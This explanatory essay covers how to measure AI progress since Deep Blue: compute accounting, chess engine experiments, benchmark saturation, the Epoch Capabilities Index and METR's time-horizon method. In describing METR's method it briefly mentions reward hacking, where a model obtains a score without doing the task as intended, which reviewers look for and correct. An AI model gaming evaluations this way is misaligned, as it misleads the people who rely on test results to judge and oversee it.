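# How fast AI has advanced since Deep Blue, and how to tell whether it is speeding up

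## What drives AI progress, and what "speeding up" means

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 games to 2.5. It was the first computer to win a match against a reigning champion under standard tournament time controls, according to IBM's history of the machine, *Deep Blue*. It could only play chess. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859. He had found it working with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, which also writes software and answers questions in ordinary language. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician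 just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

### Training a model and running it

Claude is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called parameters that a computer combines with an input, by multiplying and adding, to produce an output. A training program sets the parameters by running the network on examples and repeatedly adjusting them to improve its outputs. A language model is a neural network trained this way to predict the next token of a text, which is roughly a short word. Further training enables the model to hold a conversation, write a program or operate a computer.

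Training produces the model, and running it is called inference. Researchers measure the computation used for both in FLOP, which are arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) uses a standard approximation in which total training FLOP is about 6 × parameters × tokens of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

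The cost of training limits what developers can build, and the cost of running limits how many people can use it and for how long. The two can move separately. Thompson (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of running a model at a fixed level of benchmark performance was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, even as many new records came from models that cost more to run. According to *AI scaling*, from the research group Epoch AI, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, make the distinction between training and running a little less clear, because they use extra computing when they run to produce better answers. Most of the accounting below still concerns training, because the data on it cover a longer period.

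### Hardware, software and money

Three inputs raise what a model can do.

Hardware improves when a dollar buys more computing speed. This is price-performance, and it rises as manufacturers design better chips.

Software improves when a developer can reach the same capability with less training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts algorithms, data quality and training techniques as software. Older work often lists data as a separate input. For example, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an OpenAI paper, names algorithms, data and compute as the three drivers. Including data in software makes sense here because better data also reduces the compute needed for the same result.

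Money buys more chips to run side by side, and more time on them. It multiplies with hardware. If a developer spends three times as much on a training run, and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, the run gets 4.5 times the compute. The current figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* fit together in roughly this way: training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold, which multiply to 5.2, against a measured growth in training compute of 5-fold. (The periods differ, so the match is partly luck.)

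A price in dollars combines the effects of all these inputs, which is the main reason to measure them separately. Hernandez and Brown report that the computing needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition fell 10-fold over about four years. In a public contest to reach the same accuracy cheaply, the cost fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. The contest figure reflects better algorithms, but also better chips, cheaper cloud rental and fuller use of the chips' speed, so it greatly overstates algorithmic progress.

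### Effective compute

Having separated the inputs, researchers often want to put them back together in one number. That number is effective compute:

Effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain from software since a chosen date

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods that need one-eighth as much compute as those of the reference year. The model's effective compute is 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount a developer using the reference year's methods would have needed to train an equally capable model.

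Hernandez and Brown made an early estimate of growth in effective compute. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Over the same period, the compute needed to match AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in 2012, fell 25-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. Hernandez and Brown called this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper, and the software half is based on a single image task. They thought the 25-fold figure was probably too low. A comparison at a fixed level of performance can start only once some system has reached that level, so it leaves out the advances that made the level reachable.

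The definition has other weaknesses. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that effective compute depends on which measure of performance is used to judge old and new methods equal. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, adds that a single multiplier assumes an innovation helps small and large models equally. A single multiplier also combines two kinds of advance, reaching an existing capability with less compute and reaching a new capability. The difference matters for distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train the small model, but it does not let a frontier developer build a more capable model with the same compute.

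*GATE* uses effective compute anyway, and that seems right. Effective compute is an adequate summary of the inputs to AI progress, though a poor measure of capability.

### Converting growth rates

Publications give the same growth as a doubling time, a yearly factor or a number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. With a doubling time of d months:

- yearly factor = 2^(12/d)
- orders of magnitude a year = log₁₀ of the yearly factor, or about 3.6/d
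- doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 / log(yearly factor)

A quantity that doubles every 7 months doubles about 1.71 times a year (12/7), so it grows about 3.3-fold (2^1.71). One that doubles every 4 months doubles three times a year, so it grows 8-fold.

| Doubling time | Yearly factor | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4 | 0.15 |
| 12 months | 2 | 0.30 |
| 9 months | 2.5 | 0.40 |
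| 7 months | 3.3 | 0.52 |
| 5.2 months | 5 | 0.69 |
| 4 months | 8 | 0.90 |
| 3.6 months | 10 | 1.00 |

Orders of magnitude are convenient because they add when factors multiply. In Hernandez and Brown's example, 300,000 is 5.5 orders of magnitude and 25 is 1.4. Their product, 7.5 million, is 6.9 orders of magnitude, the sum of the two.

Rounding a doubling time can greatly change the growth it implies over several years. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that a model has an even chance of completing according to METR's fitted curve. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at 196 days and describes this as 7 months. But 196 days is about 6.4 months, which makes the yearly growth factor 3.6 instead of 3.3. Over five years, that compounds to more than 600-fold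 growth instead of about 380-fold.

People also make mistakes when comparing two rates. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with about every 210 days historically, and called this maybe 50% faster. This correctly compares the number of doublings per year, which is 56% higher at the faster rate (210/135 = 1.56). Comparing the yearly growth factors instead, 3.3 and 6.5, would wrongly suggest that progress had almost doubled in speed. When a revised set of tasks changed METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, METR imprecisely described progress as 20% more rapid. The doubling time had fallen by about 20%, but the number of doublings per year had risen by 26%.

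### Fast, faster, and faster still

Three claims hide behind the word "fast", and each needs different evidence.

To say that progress is fast, you need one growth rate and something to compare it with. Training compute, for example, grows about 5-fold a year, compared with 1.4-fold under the original Moore's law, the pattern by which chips improved for decades. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, makes a claim of this kind in its title. A single feat, however astonishing, can't show a rate because it is only one data point. This applies even to the Riemann proof, which led some people to wonder whether superintelligence had begun, as Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) reported.

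To show that progress is faster than it was, we need rates for two periods, measured on the same scale. For example, on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the older kind of model. The rise within the newer period is linear. Taken at face value, this means that progress sped up once and has stayed at the higher rate.

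Growth can slow down and still be very fast. According to Epoch AI's figures, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6-fold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since.

"Speeding up" can mean that the growth rate itself keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If one doubling takes 12 months, the next 6, the next 3 and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months. In reality some limit would stop this first, but this is the pattern people mean by an "intelligence explosion." The usual reason to expect it is a feedback loop in which AI does the research that improves AI. In the standard model, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, the outcome depends on how much software efficiency rises when cumulative research effort doubles. The loop sustains itself if efficiency more than doubles and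 fizzles out if it less than doubles. Published estimates fall on both sides of that line.

Mixing up these claims leads to bad forecasts. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted how long the time horizon would be at the end of the year. The best model's horizon was about five hours, and the long-run doubling time implied a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra allowed for a possible speed-up and guessed 24. Within weeks, a new model released only two and a half months after the old one was measured at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the forecast much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval on the new figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the roughly six and a half hours expected from a steady 7-month doubling. The measurement was therefore good reason to suspect a faster pace, but too imprecise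 to establish one by itself, let alone a pace that keeps rising.

### Why the same data can look straight or explosive

On an ordinary chart, equal distances stand for equal amounts, so the distance from 10 to 20 is the same as from 110 to 120. On a logarithmic chart, they stand for equal ratios, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as from 10 to 100. Here are two invented series that both start at 1 and end at 32,768.

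| Year | Steady series | Doublings so far | Accelerating series | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 64 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 512 | 9 | 64 | 6 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 12 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 15 | 32,768 | 15 |

The steady series grows 8-fold every year, but on an ordinary linear chart it looks like an explosion. It stays in the bottom 2% of the chart for the first three years, and seven-eighths of the total rise comes in the last year. The apparent take-off in year 4 depends only on where the chart ends. If the chart ended at year 4 and were stretched to fill the page, the take-off would appear in year 3.

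A logarithmic chart in effect plots the columns of doublings. The steady series, which doubles three times a year, becomes a straight line. The accelerating series, which doubles once in the first year, twice in the second and five times in the last, still bends upward. The two are hard to tell apart on the ordinary chart, so a steep curve there is not evidence of acceleration.

A logarithmic chart does not settle whether progress is speeding up either, because the result depends on what the vertical axis measures. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares the nearly straight line of Epoch AI's index with the steeply rising curve of METR's time horizon and argues that they are essentially the same picture with the vertical axis transformed. Equal steps on a logarithmic axis also need not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed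 METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 had been much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are factors of ten. Faster growth on such a chart may mean only that models were passing through an easier range. Acceleration therefore has to mean a rise in the growth rate on a scale chosen before looking at the data, since it is nearly always possible to find an axis afterwards that gives the result one wants.

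### The order of work

Measuring AI progress, or checking someone else's claim about it, then goes as follows:

1. Practise on chess since 1997, where game results give a well-understood scale.
2. Choose a measure of general capability.
3. Measure how much computing a dollar buys.
4. Count the computing power and the money going into AI.
5. Estimate how fast software improves, and find out why the published estimates disagree.
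6. Test whether capability growth has sped up.
7. Check whether AI is speeding up its own development.
8. Compare the trend with what AI does in real work.
9. Weigh the claim that the pace is alarming.

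## A first worked example: chess since 1997

Chess is a good place to practise, because players have measured skill on the same kind of scale for decades. The Elo system gives each player a rating computed from game results, and the gap between two ratings predicts how the players will score against each other. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives the usual formula for a player rated x points above an opponent:

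Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Players with equal ratings should each score 50%. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score 76%, and one rated 400 points above should score 91%. On the World Chess Federation's scale, the grandmaster title requires a rating of 2500. Kasparov peaked at 2851, and Magnus Carlsen reached the human record of 2882 in May 2014.

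Chess also has few inputs to separate. A program plays better if it runs on a faster computer or if someone improves the program, and a tester can change either one while keeping the other fixed. Even so, published estimates of the share of the gain that came from computing range from under a quarter to nearly nine-tenths.

### How Deep Blue chose its moves

A chess program looks ahead through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on. It scores the position at the end of each line, then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. Chess programmers call one move by one player a ply. A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so a complete search 12 plies deep would cover more than 10¹⁸ lines of play.

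Programs avoid most of that work with alpha-beta pruning. If a move would lose the queen to one reply, the program does not need to examine the other replies. When it tries the best moves first, pruning cuts the number of branches at each ply to roughly its square root, or about six. That lets a program look about twice as deep with the same amount of computation.

Deep Blue combined 30 general-purpose processors with 480 chips that could only play chess, 16 to a processor. According to Hsu (1999), who designed the chips, the processors and chips shared a 12-ply search. One processor searched the first four plies, reaching about a thousand positions. All 30 processors then searched four plies further, reaching about a million, and the chess chips searched the last four. The chips also followed sequences of captures beyond that depth until the position settled, because a score taken halfway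 through an exchange of pieces means little. The general-purpose processors handled less than 1% of the positions but controlled two-thirds of the search depth, and they extended the search to about 40 plies along lines where one side had few sensible choices.

The chips scored positions on more than 8,000 features, such as king safety and pawn structure. IBM's engineers could adjust each feature's weight in software, and did so between games of the 1997 match.

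Deep Blue's team had lost an earlier match to Kasparov, by 4 to 2, in February 1996. Before the rematch they more than doubled the number of chess chips, from 216 to 480, and roughly doubled the overall speed. They spent most of their time redesigning how the machine scored positions. Deep Blue's share of the points rose from 33% in the first match to 58% in the rematch, equivalent to a gain of about 180 Elo points. Six games per match are far too few to measure such a gain reliably, and even if each match had lasted thousands of games, the results couldn't have shown how much of the gain came from the extra chips and how much from the better scoring.

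### How fast was Deep Blue?

People usually quote Deep Blue's speed as 200 million positions a second. Its 480 chips could each examine 2 to 2.5 million, for a theoretical maximum of about a billion, but the machine could not keep them all busy. According to IBM's engineers, its speed was typically close to 200 million in quiet positions and about 100 million in positions full of threats. Over the match, it averaged 126 million in searches longer than a minute.

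Comparing Deep Blue with other computers requires a more general unit, and here the published figures differ by a factor of 700. TOP500's *SP P2SC 120 MHz* lists Deep Blue at 11.38 billion FLOP a second on a standard test that solves linear equations, which placed it 259th in the June 1997 ranking of the world's fastest computers. The theoretical peak in the same entry, 15.36 billion, equals the output of 32 general processors running at 120 MHz with four operations per clock cycle. That peak therefore excludes the chess chips, which did nearly all the searching and weren't built for this kind of arithmetic.

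Hsu instead estimated how much computing a general-purpose computer would need to replace the chips. It would take up to 40,000 instructions to do a chip's work on one position, or 8 trillion instructions a second at Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions a second. This figure is closer to the work that beat Kasparov, but it is an upper estimate, because a chess chip could score thousands of features in almost no extra time, whereas a programmer writing for an ordinary computer would have left many of them out.

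The choice matters when someone uses Deep Blue as the starting point of a trend, because a modern machine's improvement looks 700 times larger against the first figure than against the second.

### New software on an old computer

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with modern software. The software was Stockfish 8, a free program released in 2016 and one of the strongest of its type. Hippke simulated 10,000 matches between Stockfish and slowed-down copies of itself, with a series of older programs for calibration. To simulate a slower machine, Hippke limited the number of positions Stockfish could examine, then used old speed tests to convert each limit into instructions per second.

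Stockfish's rating fell to 2850 when it was limited to 68 million instructions a second. A 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop chip introduced in 1994, could run 70 million. With Stockfish, an ordinary office computer could therefore have played as well as Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. Compared with the best programs for ordinary computers at the time, better software was worth 100 to 1,000 times more computing, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. Hippke put the error in the speed estimate at perhaps 20% and certainly under 50%, which is small compared with that gain.

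The saving relative to Deep Blue depends on the unit used. Dividing 8 trillion by 68 million gives a saving of about 118,000-fold. Dividing TOP500's figure of 11.38 billion by 68 million gives about 170-fold, if we ignore the difference between FLOP and instructions.

Several things make the software's contribution look larger here than it was. Hippke kept the memory constant, so the simulated 486 had more memory than many real 486s. The link to Kasparov is also loose because, as Regan points out, games between computers do not connect to the human rating scale. And Stockfish's developers set its scoring weights using enormous numbers of automated test games. A programmer in 1994 who knew every idea in Stockfish would still have lacked the computing power to tune it, so part of the apparent software gain came from later hardware.

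### Old software on a new computer

*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) explains why a test in one direction isn't enough. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wanted to know how much further software might improve if research on it expanded enormously, and progress in chess had been measured well for a long time. Because programmers write for the computers they have, a modern program may beat an old one either because it is better at any speed or because its design suits fast machines. Christiano therefore distinguished between better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers, and offered a prize of up to $10,000 for an experiment that could tell them apart.

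The proposal was to run two matches. In the first, the old program plays on the hardware of its day, and the tester finds how little computing the new program needs to beat it. This measures improvement at the job the old program was written for, though it may understate that improvement because few people still work on playing well with so little computing. In the second, the new program plays on modern hardware, and the tester finds how much computing the old program needs to keep up. This result also includes gains from adapting programs to faster machines.

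Hippke took up the second match in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). The first attempt, which used Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s, failed because Stockfish won all 1,000 games. An Elo gap can't be computed from a perfect score, because the formula reaches 100% only at an infinite lead.

So Hippke compared two versions of Stockfish instead, version 3 from 2013 and version 13 from 2021. A good desktop processor costing under $1,000 had become about 8 times faster over those years. Giving version 3 that much extra computing raised its rating by 189 points. The gap between the versions was 379 points on a public rating list based on games among many programs, and 631 points in the Stockfish developers' tests of new versions against old ones, which inflate differences. Computing therefore explained 50% of the gain on the first figure and 30% on the second,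 and software explained the rest. All of these games were fast, lasting 30 seconds or less.

Version 3 needed about 32 times as much computing to match version 13. This gives a way to divide the progress between hardware and software without using Elo. Hardware contributed a factor of 8 and software a factor of 32, so effective compute grew 256-fold, or eight doublings, of which three (38%) came from hardware. Hippke also slowed the new version down until the old one could match it, and got a factor of about 30. The test was only ten games, but it suggests that adaptation to faster machines made little difference over eight years.

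Silver (2014) ran an earlier, cruder test, described in *Komodo 8*, after hearing two strong players argue that chess programs had improved only because computers had. Silver put the latest version of Komodo on a smartphone and gave Deep Shredder 10, a top program of 2006, a desktop computer about 50 times faster. Komodo won 5–1. Six games are too few to measure the advantage precisely, and the old program may not have used the new processor efficiently, but the result is enough to reject the claim that software had not progressed.

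### The split depends on which is changed first

Hippke later rented a cloud server and played Rebel 6 against Stockfish 13 over 1,911 games. Rebel drew 18 and won none, which put it 941 points behind. Together with the earlier results, this roughly covers all four combinations of old and new.

| | Mid-1990s desktop | Modern computer |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2415 | 2689 |
| Stockfish | about 2850 | 3630 |

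The 2850 rating is for Stockfish 8 on the simulated 486, and the 3630 rating is for Stockfish 13. Rebel's 2415 comes from a 90 MHz Pentium, which was somewhat faster than the 486, so Stockfish 8 would probably have rated above 2850 on Rebel's hardware.

From the top left to the bottom right, the gain is 1,215 points. If the owner of the old machine buys a new computer first and new software afterwards, the computer adds 274 points and the software 941, so the computer accounts for 23% of the gain, the figure Hippke gave. If the owner changes the software first, Stockfish adds about 435 points on the old machine and the new computer then adds 780, so the computer accounts for 64%.

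Both calculations are correct. About 500 of the 1,215 points appear only when the new program runs on the new computer, and each calculation attributes all of them to whichever was added second.

Newer programs use a faster computer more efficiently to search deeper. They examine unpromising moves less deeply, and they drop a line early if the opponent would be losing even with two moves in a row. Regan credits these two ideas with much of the gain from software. Together they reduce the number of branches followed at each ply from about six to under two. Ten times as much computing adds about 1.3 plies of depth at six branches per ply, compared with 3.3 at two.

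The level of play used for the comparison matters in the same way. Christiano concluded from Hippke's data for Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, that modern software could have won that tournament with about 50 times less computing. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of the same computing by far more than 1,000-fold, so hardware had mattered much more at the 1995 standard. But Rebel, running at modern speeds, needed about 800 times as much computing as Stockfish 13 to match it, and no affordable amount would bring a program of that age up to the standard of today's best. The figures of 50 and 800 involve different programs, so the gap between them measures adaptation only roughly, but adaptation over those 25 years was clearly large.

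### Why a regression gives computing most of the credit

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected ratings and computing power for 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019. They fitted a straight line relating rating to the logarithm of computing power. Each tenfold rise in computing power went with 242 more Elo points, enough to score 80% against the lower-rated program. The line accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings.

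The 88% figure measures how closely ratings followed computing, not how much of the gain computing caused. It therefore doesn't contradict Hippke, who attributed at most half of the gain to computing.

Suppose that ten times as much computing adds 120 points to any program's rating, that computing grows tenfold every seven years, and that programmers add another 120 points through better software in the same seven years. A regression of ratings on computing alone then gives a slope of 240 points per tenfold increase and accounts for 100% of the variation, although computing caused only half of the gain. The slope includes the other half because software improved in step with computing and was left out of the equation. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

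The real data come close to this pattern. The computing power that chess programs used grew about 38% a year over the whole period, or tenfold every seven years, while researchers steadily improved the programs. Thompson and colleagues assign the remaining 12% to things like algorithmic improvement independent of computing power, so the 88% they attribute to computing power includes any improvement in the programs that coincided with faster machines.

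Experiments that hold the program fixed show how much the slope can vary. The last column of the table converts each result to a tenfold rise.

| Program | Change in computing | Elo gained | Per tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houdini 3, very slow | 2-fold (2,000 to 4,000 positions a move) | 303 | about 1,010 |
| Houdini 3, fast | 2-fold (2 to 4 million positions a move) | 79 | about 260 |
| Stockfish 3 | 8-fold | 189 | about 210 |
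| Rebel 6 | about 190-fold | 274 | about 120 |

The Houdini figures come from games between copies of the same program, which probably makes them too high. Even so, the value of extra computing clearly depends on the program and falls as the program gets faster. An average of 242 points over six decades doesn't show either effect. That average is close to the 200 points per tenfold increase in speed that Deep Blue's engineers assumed when they planned their hardware, so it may have been about right for 1990s machines. But it would be a poor guide to how much Rebel gains from a modern computer.

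Thompson and colleagues argue that the relationship is causal because engineers' experiments have repeatedly shown that more computing makes a given program play better. Those experiments establish that computing helps, but not that it accounts for the whole slope. Thompson and colleagues also concede that their causal argument may be weaker for chess after 1997, when the cost of the computing used fell and developers had less reason to prove that extra computing was worth paying for.

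Cases in which computing power and software diverged are more informative than a long period when both rose. Regan rated players by the quality of their individual moves, as judged by a strong chess program. He rated Deep Blue's 1997 play at 2850, plus or minus 190, and the play of Pocket Fritz, running on a phone in 2009, at 2905, plus or minus 165. The phone had far less computing power than Deep Blue, so better software must have made up the difference.

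A second set of records can sometimes separate the effects of inputs that changed together. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the top rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list rose steadily from 1984 to 2018, except in 2008, when it jumped by about four years' worth of normal progress. The association had moved some programs to a faster computer at the same time as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, entered the list. Two other rating lists that kept their old hardware also recorded a large jump, but it was about 120 points smaller. The average program on the Swedish list gained a similar amount that year, so the faster hardware accounts for about 120 points of the jump, and Deep Rybka 3 for most of the rest.

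### Go

Go is harder to search than chess. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue.

That number is rougher than it looks. AlphaGo ran on 2,248 chips of several types. The estimate counts each chip as 16 processors, as in IBM's machine, which gives about 36,000, or 75 times Deep Blue's 480. It then multiplies by 100 to account for twenty years of improvements in chips. The paper notes that the true figure could be much higher, since a single one of AlphaGo's specialised chips contained about 65,000 multiplying units. The estimate also leaves out the computing DeepMind used to train AlphaGo's neural networks before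 the match, a stage Deep Blue did not have.

Across 104 observations of Go programs, a tenfold rise in computing was associated with a gain of 246 Elo points, almost exactly the same as in chess. But computing accounted for only 49% of the variation in strength. Go programs with similar computing power differed widely, so ideas could have mattered more than in chess. One such idea was Monte Carlo tree search, a search method introduced in 2006 that greatly strengthened Go programs. The similarity between the Go and chess gains is probably partly a coincidence, since each figure combines the effect of more computing with that of software improvements made at the same time.

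### Chess programs in 2026

The best programs are now so far ahead of people that only other programs can test them. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish 18, released on January 31, at 3553 in short games, 3627 in long ones and 3665 in very long ones. That is 470 points higher than Stockfish 9, from February 2018, in short games, but only 268 points higher in very long ones. The same software improvements add fewer points when the program has plenty of time to calculate.

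Stockfish 19 followed later in 2026 and gained up to 44 more points over version 18 in the developers' tests. Gains like this come from software, because the tests compare versions on equal terms. The main public rating lists also remove the effect of faster chips. Their testers adjust thinking times to the speed of one processor, an Intel model from 2013, as Banks explains in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (25th July)*.

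The developers have also described progress by how much less computing newer versions need. A user who moved from Stockfish 14 to Stockfish 17 could analyse games at least 6 times faster at about the same quality. Those versions came out a little over three years apart, so the reduction was about 1.75-fold a year. From version 3 to version 13, it was 32-fold in eight years, or about 1.5-fold a year. The two figures come from different tests, so they are weak evidence that software progress in chess has sped up.

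Ratings would be even worse evidence, because Elo in chess probably has a ceiling. Nearly everyone expects a perfectly played game to end in a draw. Regan argues that if a strong program can draw some fraction of its games against any opponent, there is a limit to how far any opponent's rating can be above its own. A program that drew one game in ten against a perfect player and lost the rest would score 5%, which puts the perfect player only about 510 points higher. As programs approach the ceiling, their ratings have to flatten, even if developers keep finding ways to reach the same strength with less computing.

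## Choosing a measure of general capability

A chess rating works well because being good at chess is almost the same as winning games. Most of what a general-purpose model does has no opponent and no final result, so researchers give it tests instead. Each test has been useful for only a few years.

### Why tests wear out

In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The winner's error rate, with five guesses allowed per photograph, fell from 28% in 2010 to about 16% in 2012, when AlexNet won, and about 2% in 2017, the contest's final year.

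Scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, also approached their ceiling. Random guessing gives about 25%. When researchers published MMLU in 2020, GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-3, the best model at the time, scored 43.9%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, and then AI companies stopped reporting the score. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

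Scores also understate progress near the ceiling. If the highest possible score is 93.5%, GPT-4 fell 7.1 points short and GPT-4.1 fell 3.3 points short. The shortfall more than halved, although the score rose by less than 4 points.

In 2026, models solved GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Experts with PhDs in the relevant field score about 65%. Anthropic reported 94.6% for its Claude Mythos Preview in April. Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling* puts all the frontier models between 91% and 95%, with the top three less than half a point apart, a difference of less than one question.

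*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that no benchmark can distinguish a bad model from a terrible one when both score 0%, or a good model from a superb one when both score 100%. Models now pass quickly through the range in between, where a benchmark can tell them apart.

No single measure of general capability covers 1997 to 2026. METR's time horizons start with models from 2019, and Epoch AI had to add an older result for GPT-3.5 to extend its index back to March 2022. For earlier years, researchers have to track one task at a time, such as chess.

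### Head-to-head comparisons

One way to avoid the ceiling is to keep using Elo. Some leaderboards show a user two models' answers to the same request, count the preferred answer as a win for its model, and compute ratings as in chess. Users can always compare a new model with others, so the scale has no maximum.

The ratings also have a clear meaning, since a 400-point gap means the higher-rated model has 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison. But Lewis points out that a model that beats another in 99.9% of coding contests has odds of about 1,000 to 1 without being 1,000 times better at coding. A small but consistent advantage is enough to win nearly every contest. Users also vote for the answers they like, which may not be the correct ones.

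### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, so that a new one can take over as an old one wears out. It assumes that one number describes each model's capability and that the chance of success on a benchmark's tasks is

σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- θ is the model's capability.
- b is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the capability at which a model scores 50%.
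- a is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores climb as capability passes b.

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It is the same S-shaped curve as in the Elo formula, but here a benchmark takes the place of the opponent.

Take two invented tests, both with a slope of 1. Test 1 has difficulty 0 and test 2 has difficulty 2.

| Model | Score on test 1 | Score on test 2 | Capability (θ) |
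|---|---|---|---|
| X | 27% | 5% | −1 |
| Y | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| Z | not taken | 73% | 3 |

On test 1, a score of 27% puts X one unit below the test's difficulty and 88% puts Y two units above it, so Y is three units ahead of X. Z took only test 2 and scored 73%, which is one unit above that test's difficulty and puts Z one unit ahead of Y and four ahead of X. The calculation would still work if X had never taken test 2, because Y took both tests and links them.

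In practice nobody knows the difficulties or slopes beforehand, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores. Ho and colleagues did this for about 200 models and 40 benchmarks. The method is very cheap because it uses existing scores.

The formula doesn't fix the scale. Its predictions stay the same if we add 100 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Lewis notes that GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version of the scale. If, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 1.7 on that version, one old unit would equal 20 points, and a model at 3.2 would move to 160. Because the zero is arbitrary, ratios between scores are meaningless, so these scores don't show that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5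 Sonnet.

Small gaps between scores mean little because the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range from 151.5 to 158.4. Scores also depend on whose version of the index is used. Anthropic runs its own version, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the group's work, too few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones for Anthropic's scores to be comparable with the published ECI.

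The index's main weakness is that flaws in its benchmarks carry over to its scores. It also reduces each model to a single number, which hides whether a model is superb at mathematics but mediocre at something else. Even so, it is the best general-purpose choice for comparing many models over several years, because it doesn't depend on any one test remaining useful throughout.

### METR's time horizon

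The ECI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from how models score on it. METR measures difficulty separately, by timing people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method, which in outline goes as follows:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
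2. The AI attempts each task six times, within a limit on time and tokens.
3. Software and human reviewers look for reward hacking, in which a model gets the score without doing the task as intended, and the reviewers correct the results.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape as before, which predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

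Suppose a model's fitted curve crosses 50% at two hours, and halving a task's length doubles the odds of success. The odds are then 1 to 1 at two hours, 2 to 1 (67%) at one hour and 4 to 1 (80%) at half an hour, so the model has a 50% time horizon of two hours and an 80% time horizon of half an hour. METR publishes both, but not a 99% horizon, because that would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result.

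The unit is easy to understand, but people still misread it. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster when they succeed. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

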